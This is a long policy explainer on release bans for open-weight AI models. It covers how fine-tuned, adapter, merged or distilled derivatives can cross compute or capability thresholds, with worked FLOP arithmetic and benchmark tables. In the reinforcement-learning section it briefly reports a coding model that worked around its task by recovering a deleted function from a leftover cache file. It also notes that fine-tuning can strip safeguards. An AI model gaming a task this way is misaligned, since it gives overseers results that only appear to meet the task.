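# Release bans and modified AI models: who answers when a fine-tuned, merged or distilled derivative crosses the threshold

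## How a lawfully released model can later cross a release threshold

Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model. Some draft treaties, bills and advocacy plans would ban developers from publishing such models above a release threshold, which is a set level of training compute or measured capability. The main argument for a ban is that developers cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded, whereas they can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on their own servers.

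A release ban applies to a model as it is on the day of publication. But anyone with a copy can train it further or combine it with other models and publish the result, which may cross the release threshold even if the original did not. Whoever drafts the ban therefore has to decide which act it forbids and who it applies to.

Washington debated a release ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Meta, have signed an open letter in favour of open weights. Astral Codex Ten's essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* finds most AI safety organisations quietly neutral, though a few have proposed policies that would in effect end open weights. Anthropic did not sign the letter and instead declared support for "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities".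 Applying that position requires someone to measure a model's capabilities and a date for doing so.

### Weights, compute and capability

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts to improve a model's outputs. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes open weights from open source because many "open" releases leave out the training data or full code needed to rebuild the model from scratch. However, the weights are enough to modify it. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards at little cost, and well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Licence terms offer limited protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but they were allegedly still used for Chinese military purposes.

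Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps that went into making the weights, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For most language models a short formula gives a fair estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments the model trains on. The 6 comes from adding the operations per parameter for each token: about two to run the token forward through the model, a multiplication and an addition, and about four for the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for any given token, N counts only the active ones. The formula leaves out some work. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate the attempts it then learns from, which takes roughly another two operations per parameter for each token.

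A compute threshold is practical because a developer can calculate training compute before training starts, from the planned number of parameters and training tokens, without testing anything. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, since better data or a better training method can yield a stronger model for the same number of operations. Model size also gives only an approximate idea of relative risk, even with a gap as wide as the one Özcan and colleagues point out among the ten most downloaded open text models in mid-2025, some of which were about 400 times larger than others.

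A capability threshold is based directly on a model's performance, such as its score on a set of tests or a finding that it gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack. This is closer to the harm that a ban is meant to prevent, but it requires an evaluation, and the result depends on which tests the evaluator picks and how hard they try to draw out the model's abilities.

Modifying a model can change its training compute and its capability by very different amounts. If a rule counts all the training behind a model, every further training run raises the total, though it may raise or lower the model's capability. A publisher could use a great deal of compute to teach a model Icelandic and take it over a compute threshold without making it more dangerous. A short training run focused on hacking tasks might take the same model over a capability threshold while adding little to the total.

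### Four kinds of modification, three possible addressees

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, either on new examples or, in reinforcement learning, on scored attempts at a task. It can change every weight. An adapter is a small file of added parameters that changes the model's behaviour when a user loads the two together, so its maker can publish the adapter without republishing the base model. A merge combines the weights of several models into one, in the simplest case by averaging them, usually with little or no training. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so the student's maker doesn't need the teacher's weights.

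A model made in any of these ways is a derivative. Hosting platforms often also use the word for quantised copies, which store the same weights at lower precision to save memory. Quantising involves little or no new training, so it matters to a release ban only when the original model was already above the threshold.

A ban could apply to any of three parties. The publisher takes the last step before the model crosses the threshold, by making the derivative and putting it online. The original developer trained the base model and knows best what went into it, but can't control a stranger's copy. The hosting platform stores the file and can take it down, but didn't train the model and may know very little about it.

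### A running example

A hypothetical case makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose a law forbids anyone to publish the weights of a model above 1e24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Developer A trains a model of 20 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. By the formula, its training compute is

6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (7 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP,

or 8.4e23, which is 16 per cent under the line. A publishes the weights, lawfully. Publisher B downloads them and adds 2e23 FLOP of fine-tuning. That is a serious training run, equivalent to about 1.7 trillion further tokens. B uploads the finished model to platform C, where anyone can download it. The training behind the uploaded model now comes to 1.04e24 FLOP.

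The public now has access to a model that took more than 1e24 FLOP in total to train, which is the outcome the law was meant to prevent, but it is unclear whether anyone broke the ban. A published only one model, which was below the threshold. B used a fifth of the permitted training compute and could say that its own work never came near the limit. C did no training.

Whether the upload crosses the threshold depends partly on how compute is counted. A cumulative count adds the base model's compute to B's, which puts the upload over the threshold. An incremental count includes only B's 2e23 FLOP. Existing laws and bills differ on which count to use. B can calculate the cumulative total only if A has disclosed how many tokens it used, or enough information to estimate that number. A also released its model 1.6e23 FLOP below the limit, and a well-funded stranger could be expected to add that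 much compute eventually. Whether A should be held responsible for that is a separate question from whether B should.

The problem gets worse with a longer chain. Suppose B stops after adding 1e23 and publishes a model with a total of 9.4e23, which is still lawful. Someone else then adds another 1e23 to B's model. The total is again 1.04e24, but the person who crossed the threshold did so with a run half the size of B's in the earlier example, using work by two earlier parties, one of whom that person may never have heard of.

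### A forbidden ancestor or a lawful one

Legal and policy texts often fail to distinguish two situations that need different rules. If A in the example had trained on 9 trillion tokens instead of 7, its model would have used 1.08e24 FLOP, and A would break the ban by publishing it. If B then fine-tuned that model and uploaded the result, B would be passing on a forbidden model in altered form. A would be the first offender, and a rule against publishing "any model above the threshold, or any derivative of one" would cover B as well. Derivatives of stolen or leaked weights fit the same pattern. Derivatives of large models released before the ban took effect also fit it, though less neatly, since the developers of those models broke no rule at the time and the copies are still in circulation.

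In the original example, with 7 trillion training tokens, A's model is below the threshold and crosses it only when modified. The words "any derivative of one" therefore don't cover B's upload. The rest of the rule covers it only if the rule specifies how to measure a modified model. A drafter who has covered derivatives of banned models can easily believe that the rule covers all derivatives.

### How many derivatives there are

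There are many others like B. On Hugging Face, the main hosting platform for open models, Qwen, a series of models by the Chinese company Alibaba, has the most derivatives. The platform's autumn 2026 report counts more than 170,000 of them, out of more than 3 million public models of all kinds, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). The August figure was 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day, according to Hugging Face's summer report as quoted by Constellation Research. Google's models came next with 82,506.

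These counts are uncertain. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure for the same month. Different counting methods may explain some of the gap. One public tool, the *Hugging Face Model Derivatives Explorer*, finds derivatives through the base-model tag on each model's page and follows the chain for up to ten generations. Such a count misses any model whose page lacks the tag, and it changes with the number of generations included.

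A ban written for complete, freshly trained models would be a poor fit for much of what people make from existing models. *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table on the platform, lists 134,553 Qwen derivatives. About seven in ten (94,320) are adapters, which are small add-on files. Another 28,908 are fine-tuned models and 9,564 are quantised copies. Meta's models have more fine-tuned derivatives (21,056) than adapters (13,225).

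Very few of these files could come near a release threshold. The Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, drawing on the same summer report from Hugging Face, says in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) that 85.6 per cent of models on the platform have had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while 1.5 per cent of models account for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. Among models of known size, those under a billion parameters make up 83 per cent of downloads. The relevant cases are among the largest models. Most open models above 100 billion parameters released in the United States between January and July 2026 were Chinese models that someone had fine-tuned, quantised, converted to another format or adapted to particular chips. At that scale, A and B are often in different countries, under different laws.

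B may sometimes be an AI agent rather than a person. 凤凰网 reports that in September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the platform's new repositories, which hold models, datasets and applications.

### How capable the best open models are

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Hugging Face's autumn report gives a range of two to five months, and Mozilla gives about four. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

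The lag in months hides a good deal of variation. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) issued a new edition of its Intelligence Index in late October, the gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released, scored 46, and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. 杨 (2026) reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that the best models already available for download scored 32. The new edition relied much more on private questions and long practical tasks, so the wider gap probably reflects the choice of test as well as the models.

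The gap between open models and the leading ones also varies by subject. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, two open models solved 69 per cent of tasks, compared with 74 per cent for the leader. On a test of scientific research tasks, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and most of the open models tested scored below 10 per cent. Capability thresholds for coding and laboratory science would therefore classify the same open models quite differently. If regulators set the threshold at the level of the best closed models in December 2026, the strongest open models would be a few months of progress below it in some fields and much further below it in others.

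The protection this distance provides depends on whether outsiders can close it. Astral Codex Ten's essay says that anybody can retrain an open model to "hack all day long", but also that people who download open weights today can use a model and not improve upon it. If that is right, B's 2e23 FLOP might break a compute rule without bringing the model closer to the frontier, and a capability ban would seldom have to deal with derivatives. Otherwise, A's test results on the day of release are a poor guide to what its model will become.

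## Fine-tuning: capability added by further training

Whether outsiders can bring an open model up to the frontier depends on how much capability they can add through supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples) or reinforcement learning.

### How the two methods change a model

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects prompts paired with good responses. The model reads each prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software measures how far the prediction was from the actual next token, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. It works through all the examples this way, often several times. Pretraining, the first large training run, uses the same procedure on trillions of tokens of general text.

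Fine-tuning needs far less data than training a model from scratch. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), 1,198 worked examples were enough to prepare models of up to 7 billion parameters for a travel-planning task, and about 1,000 further tasks were enough for the reinforcement learning that followed. The largest model needed 16 GPUs. The Chinese company Xiaomi worked on a bigger scale, fine-tuning Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-9B on 77.4 billion tokens, according to its technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

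Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way of scoring attempts, but no model answers. The model tries each task several times, and a grader scores every attempt. The grader may be a set of software tests, a fixed rule or another AI model. In a common version of the method, each attempt then gets an "advantage", which is its score minus the average for the group:

A = R − R̄

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a coding task pass the tests and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so a pass gets an advantage of +0.75 and a failure gets −0.25. The software adjusts the weights to make the tokens in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The base model therefore has to succeed sometimes. Otherwise, the trainer has to find easier tasks or a grader that gives partial credit.

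Reliable grading is often the hard part of fine-tuning, because a careless trainer can reward a model for working around its task. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a case that the American software company Cursor saw while training its coding model Composer 2.5. The model was supposed to rebuild a missing feature, but it recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file.

Each training step in Xiaomi's largest run used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. Generating the attempts took 43.8 per cent of the cost, updating the weights 43.5 per cent and grading 12.7 per cent. Some versions of this training also run a second, unchanged copy of the model for comparison. This adds two operations per parameter for each token to the eight used to generate the attempts and train on them, according to the formulas in *On the Interplay of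 Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025).

Reinforcement learning also takes more chip time per operation than pretraining. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 per cent of their theoretical speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining. A publisher can therefore spend a lot on chips while adding fairly little to the total FLOP count.

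### Why a small amount of training can have a large effect

According to research reviewed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. A base model may have the facts and skills for a task but rarely combine them in the right order. Fine-tuning can make it do so more reliably, with much less training than it would need to learn the material from scratch.

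A small improvement on each step of a long task can greatly raise the chance of completing it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). If training raises the success rate per step to 98 per cent, the model completes the task about 67 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that steps are independent, which real steps aren't, but it helps explain why scores on agent tasks can jump after a short training run.

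Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or mostly makes a model choose solutions it could already find. One test is to let the model try each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training only improves the choice among known solutions, the average score should rise while this best-of-many score stays flat. Both scores rose when Cursor trained Composer 2, the predecessor of Composer 2.5, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also treats reinforcement learning as able to teach a model tasks that it previously could not do however long it ran.

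The base model still limits the result. In experiments on models of only 20 million parameters, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with more pretraining had a higher ceiling on what they could reach through reinforcement learning. Cursor gave three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model different amounts of extra training on code, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards.

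The capability gained also depends on the training method. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted curves to the early part of long training runs and predicted the later part well, but different methods levelled off at different scores. A developer who tests a model with today's best method may therefore underestimate how capable someone else will make it with a later one.

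### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for improvements of this kind. Take a model trained with compute C, and measure its score after some enhancement, such as fine-tuning. Then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need for the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is

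CEG = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved the score as much as five times the training compute would have.

In one case, a language model wrote coding puzzles, tried to solve them, and trained on the solutions that a program had confirmed. This used about 0.04 per cent of the original training compute. It raised the smallest model's score by more than switching to the largest model in the family would have, and the largest model had taken 22 times as much compute to train. The gain, meaning the multiple of training compute needed for the same improvement, was therefore above 22. Most of the enhancements surveyed had gains above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute.

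These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from other papers, whose authors had reason to pick tests on which their methods did well. A very high gain may only mean that extra pretraining does little to improve scores on that test. Their simplest model gave a gain of 1,700 for one maths benchmark, and they considered some of that model's estimates implausibly high.

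The gains also varied widely between tests. Further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers improved results on hard maths tests as much as a more than 67-fold increase in training compute would have, but the equivalent increase was only about 5-fold on broader science tests. Training a model to follow instructions was equivalent to a more than 130-fold increase on some language tests and brought no gain on many others. A single figure for the gain from fine-tuning would therefore be misleading in a law.

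### Recent results on open models

Cursor's models are the best-documented case of an outside company improving a large open model. Cursor compared several base models and chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It trained the model further on mostly code data, then applied reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Xiaomi's report covers its own large models, before and after reinforcement learning, and the small Qwen model that the company fine-tuned.

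| Model | Test | Before | After | Compute added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, trained into Composer 2 | CursorBench (coding) | 36.0 | 61.3 | about 3 times the base model's |
| Kimi K2.5, trained into Composer 2 | Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3 | 61.7 | about 3 times the base model's |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, reinforcement learning only | DeepSWE (software engineering) | 58.4 | 72.6 | probably under 1% of pretraining |
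| Qwen3.5-9B, trained by Xiaomi | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 27.0 | 52.8 | 4.2e21 FLOP plus reinforcement learning |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained by Xiaomi | MiMo Cyber Bench (mini) | 5.7 | 47.0 | 4.2e21 FLOP plus reinforcement learning |

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the compute for the final Composer 2 model came from its base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The figures for Xiaomi's models are estimates from the published token counts. MiMo-V2.6-Pro uses 42 billion parameters for each token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, using about 7.6e24 FLOP. Its reinforcement learning took about 30 steps and roughly 100 billion tokens. At eight operations per parameter for each token, that adds about 0.4 per cent to the compute. Grading and discarded attempts would raise the figure somewhat. The run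 cost $2.6 million.

These results count against Astral Codex Ten's view that people who download an open model can use it but not improve on it. On CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 was 28 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Composer 2 was less than 3 points behind. CursorBench is Cursor's own test, and the company trained Composer 2 in the same software it used for testing. But outside testing gave similar results for Composer 2.5, which Cursor built from the same Kimi checkpoint with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. It scored 63 on a coding index from Artificial Analysis, compared with 67 and 65 for the leading closed models, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A release ban wouldn't apply to either Composer model, because Cursor sells access to them through its code editor, but it would apply to a publisher who did the same work and put the weights online.

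### How the share of post-training has grown

In late 2024, DeepSeek, another Chinese company, used only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU hours for post-training, or about 0.2 per cent, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Reinforcement learning for its next model, R1-Zero, took 100,000 GPU hours, or 3.75 per cent of the pretraining compute. By March 2026, about three quarters of the compute behind Composer 2 had come after Moonshot's release. For Composer 2.5, two months later, the share was 85 per cent, according to the newsletter *Model Drop* (2026).

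The trend isn't uniform, as Xiaomi's estimated 0.4 per cent in October 2026 shows. Cursor's shares include long training on code, which resembles pretraining, as well as reinforcement learning, but they show that a derivative can take several times more compute than its base. B's 2e23 FLOP in the running example is moderate by comparison. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of frontier models, gives 4.6e23 FLOP for its larger model and 1.63e23 for its smaller one.

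However, the amount of added compute can't show how much a model has improved, because a trainer can use the same amount for a larger model, more attempts, more weight updates or better grading. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) examines how to divide compute among these uses.

### Gains in one field, including cyber and biology

Xiaomi's work on Qwen3.5-9B shows that further training can improve a model much more in one field than in another. Supervised fine-tuning raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a common coding test, only from 60.0 to 61.1, but raised its score on the company's small cybersecurity test from 5.7 to 31.3. Reinforcement learning on about 1,000 tasks then brought the cybersecurity score to 47.0. Xiaomi ran this last stage separately for each field, so the cyber model and the coding model are different derivatives.

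By the usual formula of 6 × parameters × training tokens, the supervised stage took 6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (77.4 × 10⁹), or about 4.2e21 FLOP. Training A's 20-billion-parameter model on the same data would take 9.3e21 FLOP and raise its total by about 1%, from 8.4e23 to 8.49e23, still far below the 1e24 line. A cumulative compute count would therefore barely change after fine-tuning that multiplied a cyber score several times over.

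The cyber test measures whether a model can write an input that triggers a known software bug, and its tasks follow the same distribution as the training tasks. A score of 47 is therefore weak evidence of whether the model could carry out an attack. A model can be good at triggering known bugs but much worse at exploiting them. Xiaomi's large model scored 94.0 on CyberGym, which also tests the reproduction of known bugs, but only 17.8 on ExploitGym, where a model has to turn a bug into a working exploit. Three closed models scored between 22 and 30 on ExploitGym.

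Cybersecurity suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check the results automatically. Public archives hold tens of thousands of confirmed bugs, and a fixed rule is enough to determine whether the program crashed in the right place. Much of biology lacks such a check because someone would have to do the experiment. Biological capability probably depends more on what the base model already knows and on the text a fine-tuner can add. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that removing text on whole scientific fields from pretraining has more lasting effects than removing text on simple behaviours such as rudeness, which suggests that missing expertise is harder to restore than missing behaviours. A jump in capability from modest fine-tuning is therefore less likely in biology than in cybersecurity, but a fine-tuner with good data could still produce one. A drafter concerned about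 either field would need to test the derivative in that field.

### Improvements that leave the weights unchanged

A model can also become more capable without further training. A user can show it solved examples, give it software tools, let it reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and keep the best. Davidson and colleagues estimated that asking a model to reason step by step improved results on many tests as much as increasing its training compute more than ninefold. An agent program that let GPT-3.5 explore and revise its attempts beat the much larger GPT-4 on a coding test, at about 80 times the usual running cost. In another of their cases, researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and had it plan and run chemical syntheses.

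The software around a model can affect its score as much as a round of fine-tuning. Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, another coding test. Cursor got 65.1 from the same weights in its own software, and its heavily trained derivative, Composer 2, scored 73.7. Measured against Moonshot's figure instead of Cursor's, the apparent gain from training shrinks from 8.6 points to 0.7.

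Changing how long models can run can also change their ranking. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compares 26 models on a cybersecurity test for AI agents. The open model Kimi-K3 came first under the published limit of 70 messages per task, at a cost of $27, but another open model, GLM-5.3-flash, came first when the limit was 300 messages, at a cost of $2. An evaluator who stopped at 70 messages would have misidentified the most capable model.

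A rule about publishing weights can't cover these improvements, because they leave the file that A released unchanged. Someone who writes a better agent program for the model publishes software but no weights, and someone who runs the model for longer publishes nothing. If the model passes a capability threshold with the new program or the longer run, there is no derivative and so no publisher of one. A regulator could only have allowed for this when testing the original model, by using good tools and a generous running budget.

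### How large a safety margin would have to be

Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer" for this problem, in which developers take protective measures at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous, to leave room for later improvements. They thought a smaller buffer might be enough if the developer could monitor use of the model and stop risky modifications. With open weights the developer can't do this, so the buffer has to cover all the capability that others might add.

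The size of the buffer for a compute threshold depends on which modification it has to absorb. The table below shows what the limits would be for a base model like A's if the threshold were 1e24 FLOP and compute were counted cumulatively. In the last two rows, the threshold is a proxy for capability, so the limit is the model that would perform like a 1e24 FLOP model after an enhancement.

| Modification to allow for | Largest base model permitted (FLOP) | Training tokens for a 20-billion-parameter model |
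|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning adding 0.5% | 9.95e23 | 8.3 trillion |
| B's run of 2e23 FLOP | 8e23 | 6.7 trillion |
| Training on the scale of Composer 2 | 2.5e23 | 2.1 trillion |
| Training on the scale of Composer 2.5 | 1.5e23 | 1.3 trillion |
| Compute-equivalent gain of 5 | 2e23 | 1.7 trillion |
| Compute-equivalent gain of 20 | 5e22 | 0.4 trillion |

A's model, at 8.4e23 FLOP, would pass only the mildest of these tests. A margin wide enough to cover a modification as large as Composer 2's would forbid three quarters of the range below the line, including many models that nobody would ever modify on that scale. A higher line would affect real models in the same way. With the line at 1e25 FLOP, Xiaomi's two large models, pretrained with about 7.6e24 and 4.3e24 FLOP, would be lawful to publish, but a fourfold margin would lower the limit to 2.5e24 FLOP and forbid both.

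The margin also has to apply only to base models. If the law lowers the limit for everyone, a publisher can start from a model just under the new limit and push it over with further training. If the law keeps the higher limit for derivatives, B may publish a model of 9e23 FLOP that A could not lawfully have published after training it from scratch. That might be defensible, since B has used up some of the room for improvement, but someone else can still train B's model further.

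A capability threshold measures ability directly, but it still needs a wide safety margin because fine-tuning can greatly improve a model in a single field. In cybersecurity, open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a threshold at the closed frontier would leave some room. But if a regulator set the threshold at 47 on Xiaomi's cyber test and wanted to allow for the improvement Xiaomi achieved, it would have to forbid the release of any base model scoring above about 6. That limit would rule out nearly every model with any skill at the task, including those that defenders use to find and fix bugs. A developer could justify a smaller margin by fine-tuning its own model before release and measuring the result, but only for the methods and data it tried.

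## Adapters and merged models: parts that cross the line only together

A developer that fine-tunes its own model before release can't test what other people's files will add to it later. With both adapters and merges, each published part can be below a release threshold while the combination is above it.

### How a low-rank adapter works

Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. The most common kind of adapter uses low-rank adaptation, a method introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Training leaves each original matrix W as it was and adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, whose product serves as a correction:

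W' = W + BA

Here B and A are matrices, not the publisher and developer of the running example. In practice, a fixed scaling factor also multiplies BA.

Suppose W is a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, which holds 26.2 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 5,120 by 16 and A is 16 by 5,120. Each holds 81,920 numbers, so the adapter stores 163,840 numbers for this matrix, about 0.6 per cent of the original. Multiplying B by A gives a correction the same size as W, but its variety is limited because every row is a blend of the same 16 rows. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method reduced the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

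A user can permanently add BA to W, which produces an ordinary full-size derivative, or keep the files separate, so that one server can hold a single base model and many adapters. *Tina* (2025) describes a reasoning adapter for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Users can switch the reasoning on or off without storing a second copy of the model.

### How much an adapter can add

*LoRA Without Regret*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, reports that adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on maths problems, even at rank 1, the smallest possible. In supervised fine-tuning, they matched it on small and medium datasets but did worse when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity.

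This is because reinforcement learning gives the model very little information per attempt, roughly one bit for success or failure. One of the company's runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the model received at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model in that run has about 3 million parameters, far more than it needs to store that information.

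Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the adapter much further. By training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, they raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a test of school maths problems from 76 to 91 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 numbers reached only 83 per cent. In another set-up, the untrained model already scored 88.2 on this test and gained less, but its average over six maths tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1, compared with 55.2 for full fine-tuning. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, so the 26 bytes probably drew out a skill the base model already had.

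A rule that exempted small adapters would exempt some that make a large difference. Adapters are more likely to take a model over a capability threshold than a compute threshold, because they are poorly suited to the long, pretraining-like runs that add the most compute.

### Whether an adapter alone can be a forbidden release

Suppose publisher B spends its 2e23 FLOP on an adapter for A's model and uploads only the adapter. Anyone can now assemble a model trained with a total of 1.04e24 FLOP. But A's release was lawful, and B has published a file that can't generate text by itself. A user who combines the two on a private computer publishes nothing. If the law forbids only publishing the weights of a model above 1e24 FLOP, nobody has broken it.

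Exempting adapters because they can't run alone would exempt full-size derivatives too. B could fine-tune every weight, subtract A's weights from the result and upload the difference. A user could then recover B's model by adding A's weights back with a few lines of code. The uploaded file would be as large as a complete model but, like an adapter, couldn't run alone. A ban that covered only complete models would therefore be easy to avoid, so a drafter has good reason to treat releasing an adapter or a file of differences as releasing the model it forms with its base.

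The rule must then specify which base model is counted with the adapter. An adapter for A's model may also load onto someone else's fine-tuned version of it, since the matrices have the same shape. An adapter that took 0.3e23 FLOP would bring A's model to 8.7e23, which is lawful, but would bring a fine-tuned version with a total of 9.8e23 to 1.01e24. Users can also blend several adapters. The adapter's publisher can't foresee all these combinations, so it is probably fairest to count only the base model for which the publisher trained or promoted the adapter. Other combinations would escape the ban unless the ban also covered private users.

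Very small adapters would be hard to suppress even under a well-drafted rule, because anyone could still copy an adapter of 13 numbers into a message after a hosting platform removed the file.

### How merging works

The simplest merge averages the weights of two models, position by position:

θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the share of the first. With λ at one half, a weight of 0.60 in one model and 0.45 in the other becomes 0.525. Merging this way usually requires models that share a base. Fine-tuned versions of one base tend to stay close to it and to each other, so a weighted average of them often works too. In models trained separately, weights at the same position can have unrelated functions. *MergeSE* (2026), a tool for merging coding models, accepted a pair made from one base and rejected a pair from different bases,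 whose tokenizers and architectures didn't match.

Task arithmetic starts from the shared base and adds a weighted sum of each model's difference from it, its "task vector":

θ_new = θ_base + λ₁(θ₁ − θ_base) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ_base)

If the base weight in the example was 0.50, the differences are +0.10 and −0.05, and adding both in full gives 0.55. The method can combine two skills without halving the changes that produced each, but changes in opposite directions still partly cancel. Two later methods are meant to reduce this interference. TIES drops the smallest changes and then, at each position, those that go against the majority direction. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

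With all these methods, someone has to choose the settings, such as each parent's share, unless an evolutionary search automates the choice. The search software makes a batch of merges with different settings, scores them on a set of problems, and makes the next batch with settings close to those that scored best.

### When merges beat their parents

*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early result, from merging a Japanese language model with two English maths models, all made from the same 7-billion-parameter base. On a test of maths problems in Japanese, the parents scored 9.6, 18.4 and 30.0, and the merged model scored 52.0. A larger version that also stacked layers from different models scored 55.2. The search for a merging recipe ran 1,000 trials on 1,069 problems separate from the test. Fine-tuning the parents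 on those problems produced a score of at most 43.2.

The test favoured merging because an answer counted only if the reasoning was in Japanese, so a maths model could solve a problem and still fail. Much of the gain may have come from combining two skills that the parents had separately. The settings also mattered a great deal. Untuned merges of the same three parents scored 4.4 with TIES alone and 35.2 with DARE and TIES together.

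Later work on less carefully chosen parents found much smaller gains. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged random groups of public fine-tuned models, drawn from 12 versions of each of four base models, and ran 16 standard tests. Of six merging methods, only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest, reliably improved on the base model and on every individual parent, generally by less than 1 per cent.

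Choosing which models to merge helps. In *Souper-Model*, Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025) picked the strongest model for each of several dissimilar parts of a tool-use test, then tried merging them in different proportions, in steps of 0.1. Their merges beat the best parent at two model sizes, while an equal average of all the candidates fell below it. The TIES and DARE merging methods did far worse on the smaller models, scoring about 44. Because the proportions were chosen by benchmark score, some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. On an instruction-following test, the tuned merge of smaller models scored 64.0, below its best parent's 67.8.

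Developers also use merging as one step in making a model. The Accio Team's *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes two fine-tuned versions of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained for long tasks and the other for a wider range of shorter ones. A plain average of the two scored 29.0 on a test of office automation, higher than either version. It scored between them on a test of open-ended agent tasks and slightly below the better one on a third test. The team then trained the merged model further with reinforcement learning.

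| Merge | Test | Best parent | Tuned merge | Untuned merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akiba and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | Maths in Japanese | 30.0 | 52.0 | 4.4 to 35.2 |
| Maiti and colleagues, 8 billion | Tool use | 72.4 | 76.5 | 69.8 |
| Maiti and colleagues, 70 billion | Tool use | 78.6 | 80.7 | 68.3 |
| *Occamy-1.0*, 35 billion | Open-ended agent tasks | 50.8 | none | 48.3 |

A merge is thus most likely to beat its parents when they share a base, have different strengths, and someone uses a test to tune how much each contributes. None of these experiments shows a merge of two ordinary models becoming dangerous, but merging could produce a capability that requires two skills at once, as solving maths problems in Japanese does.

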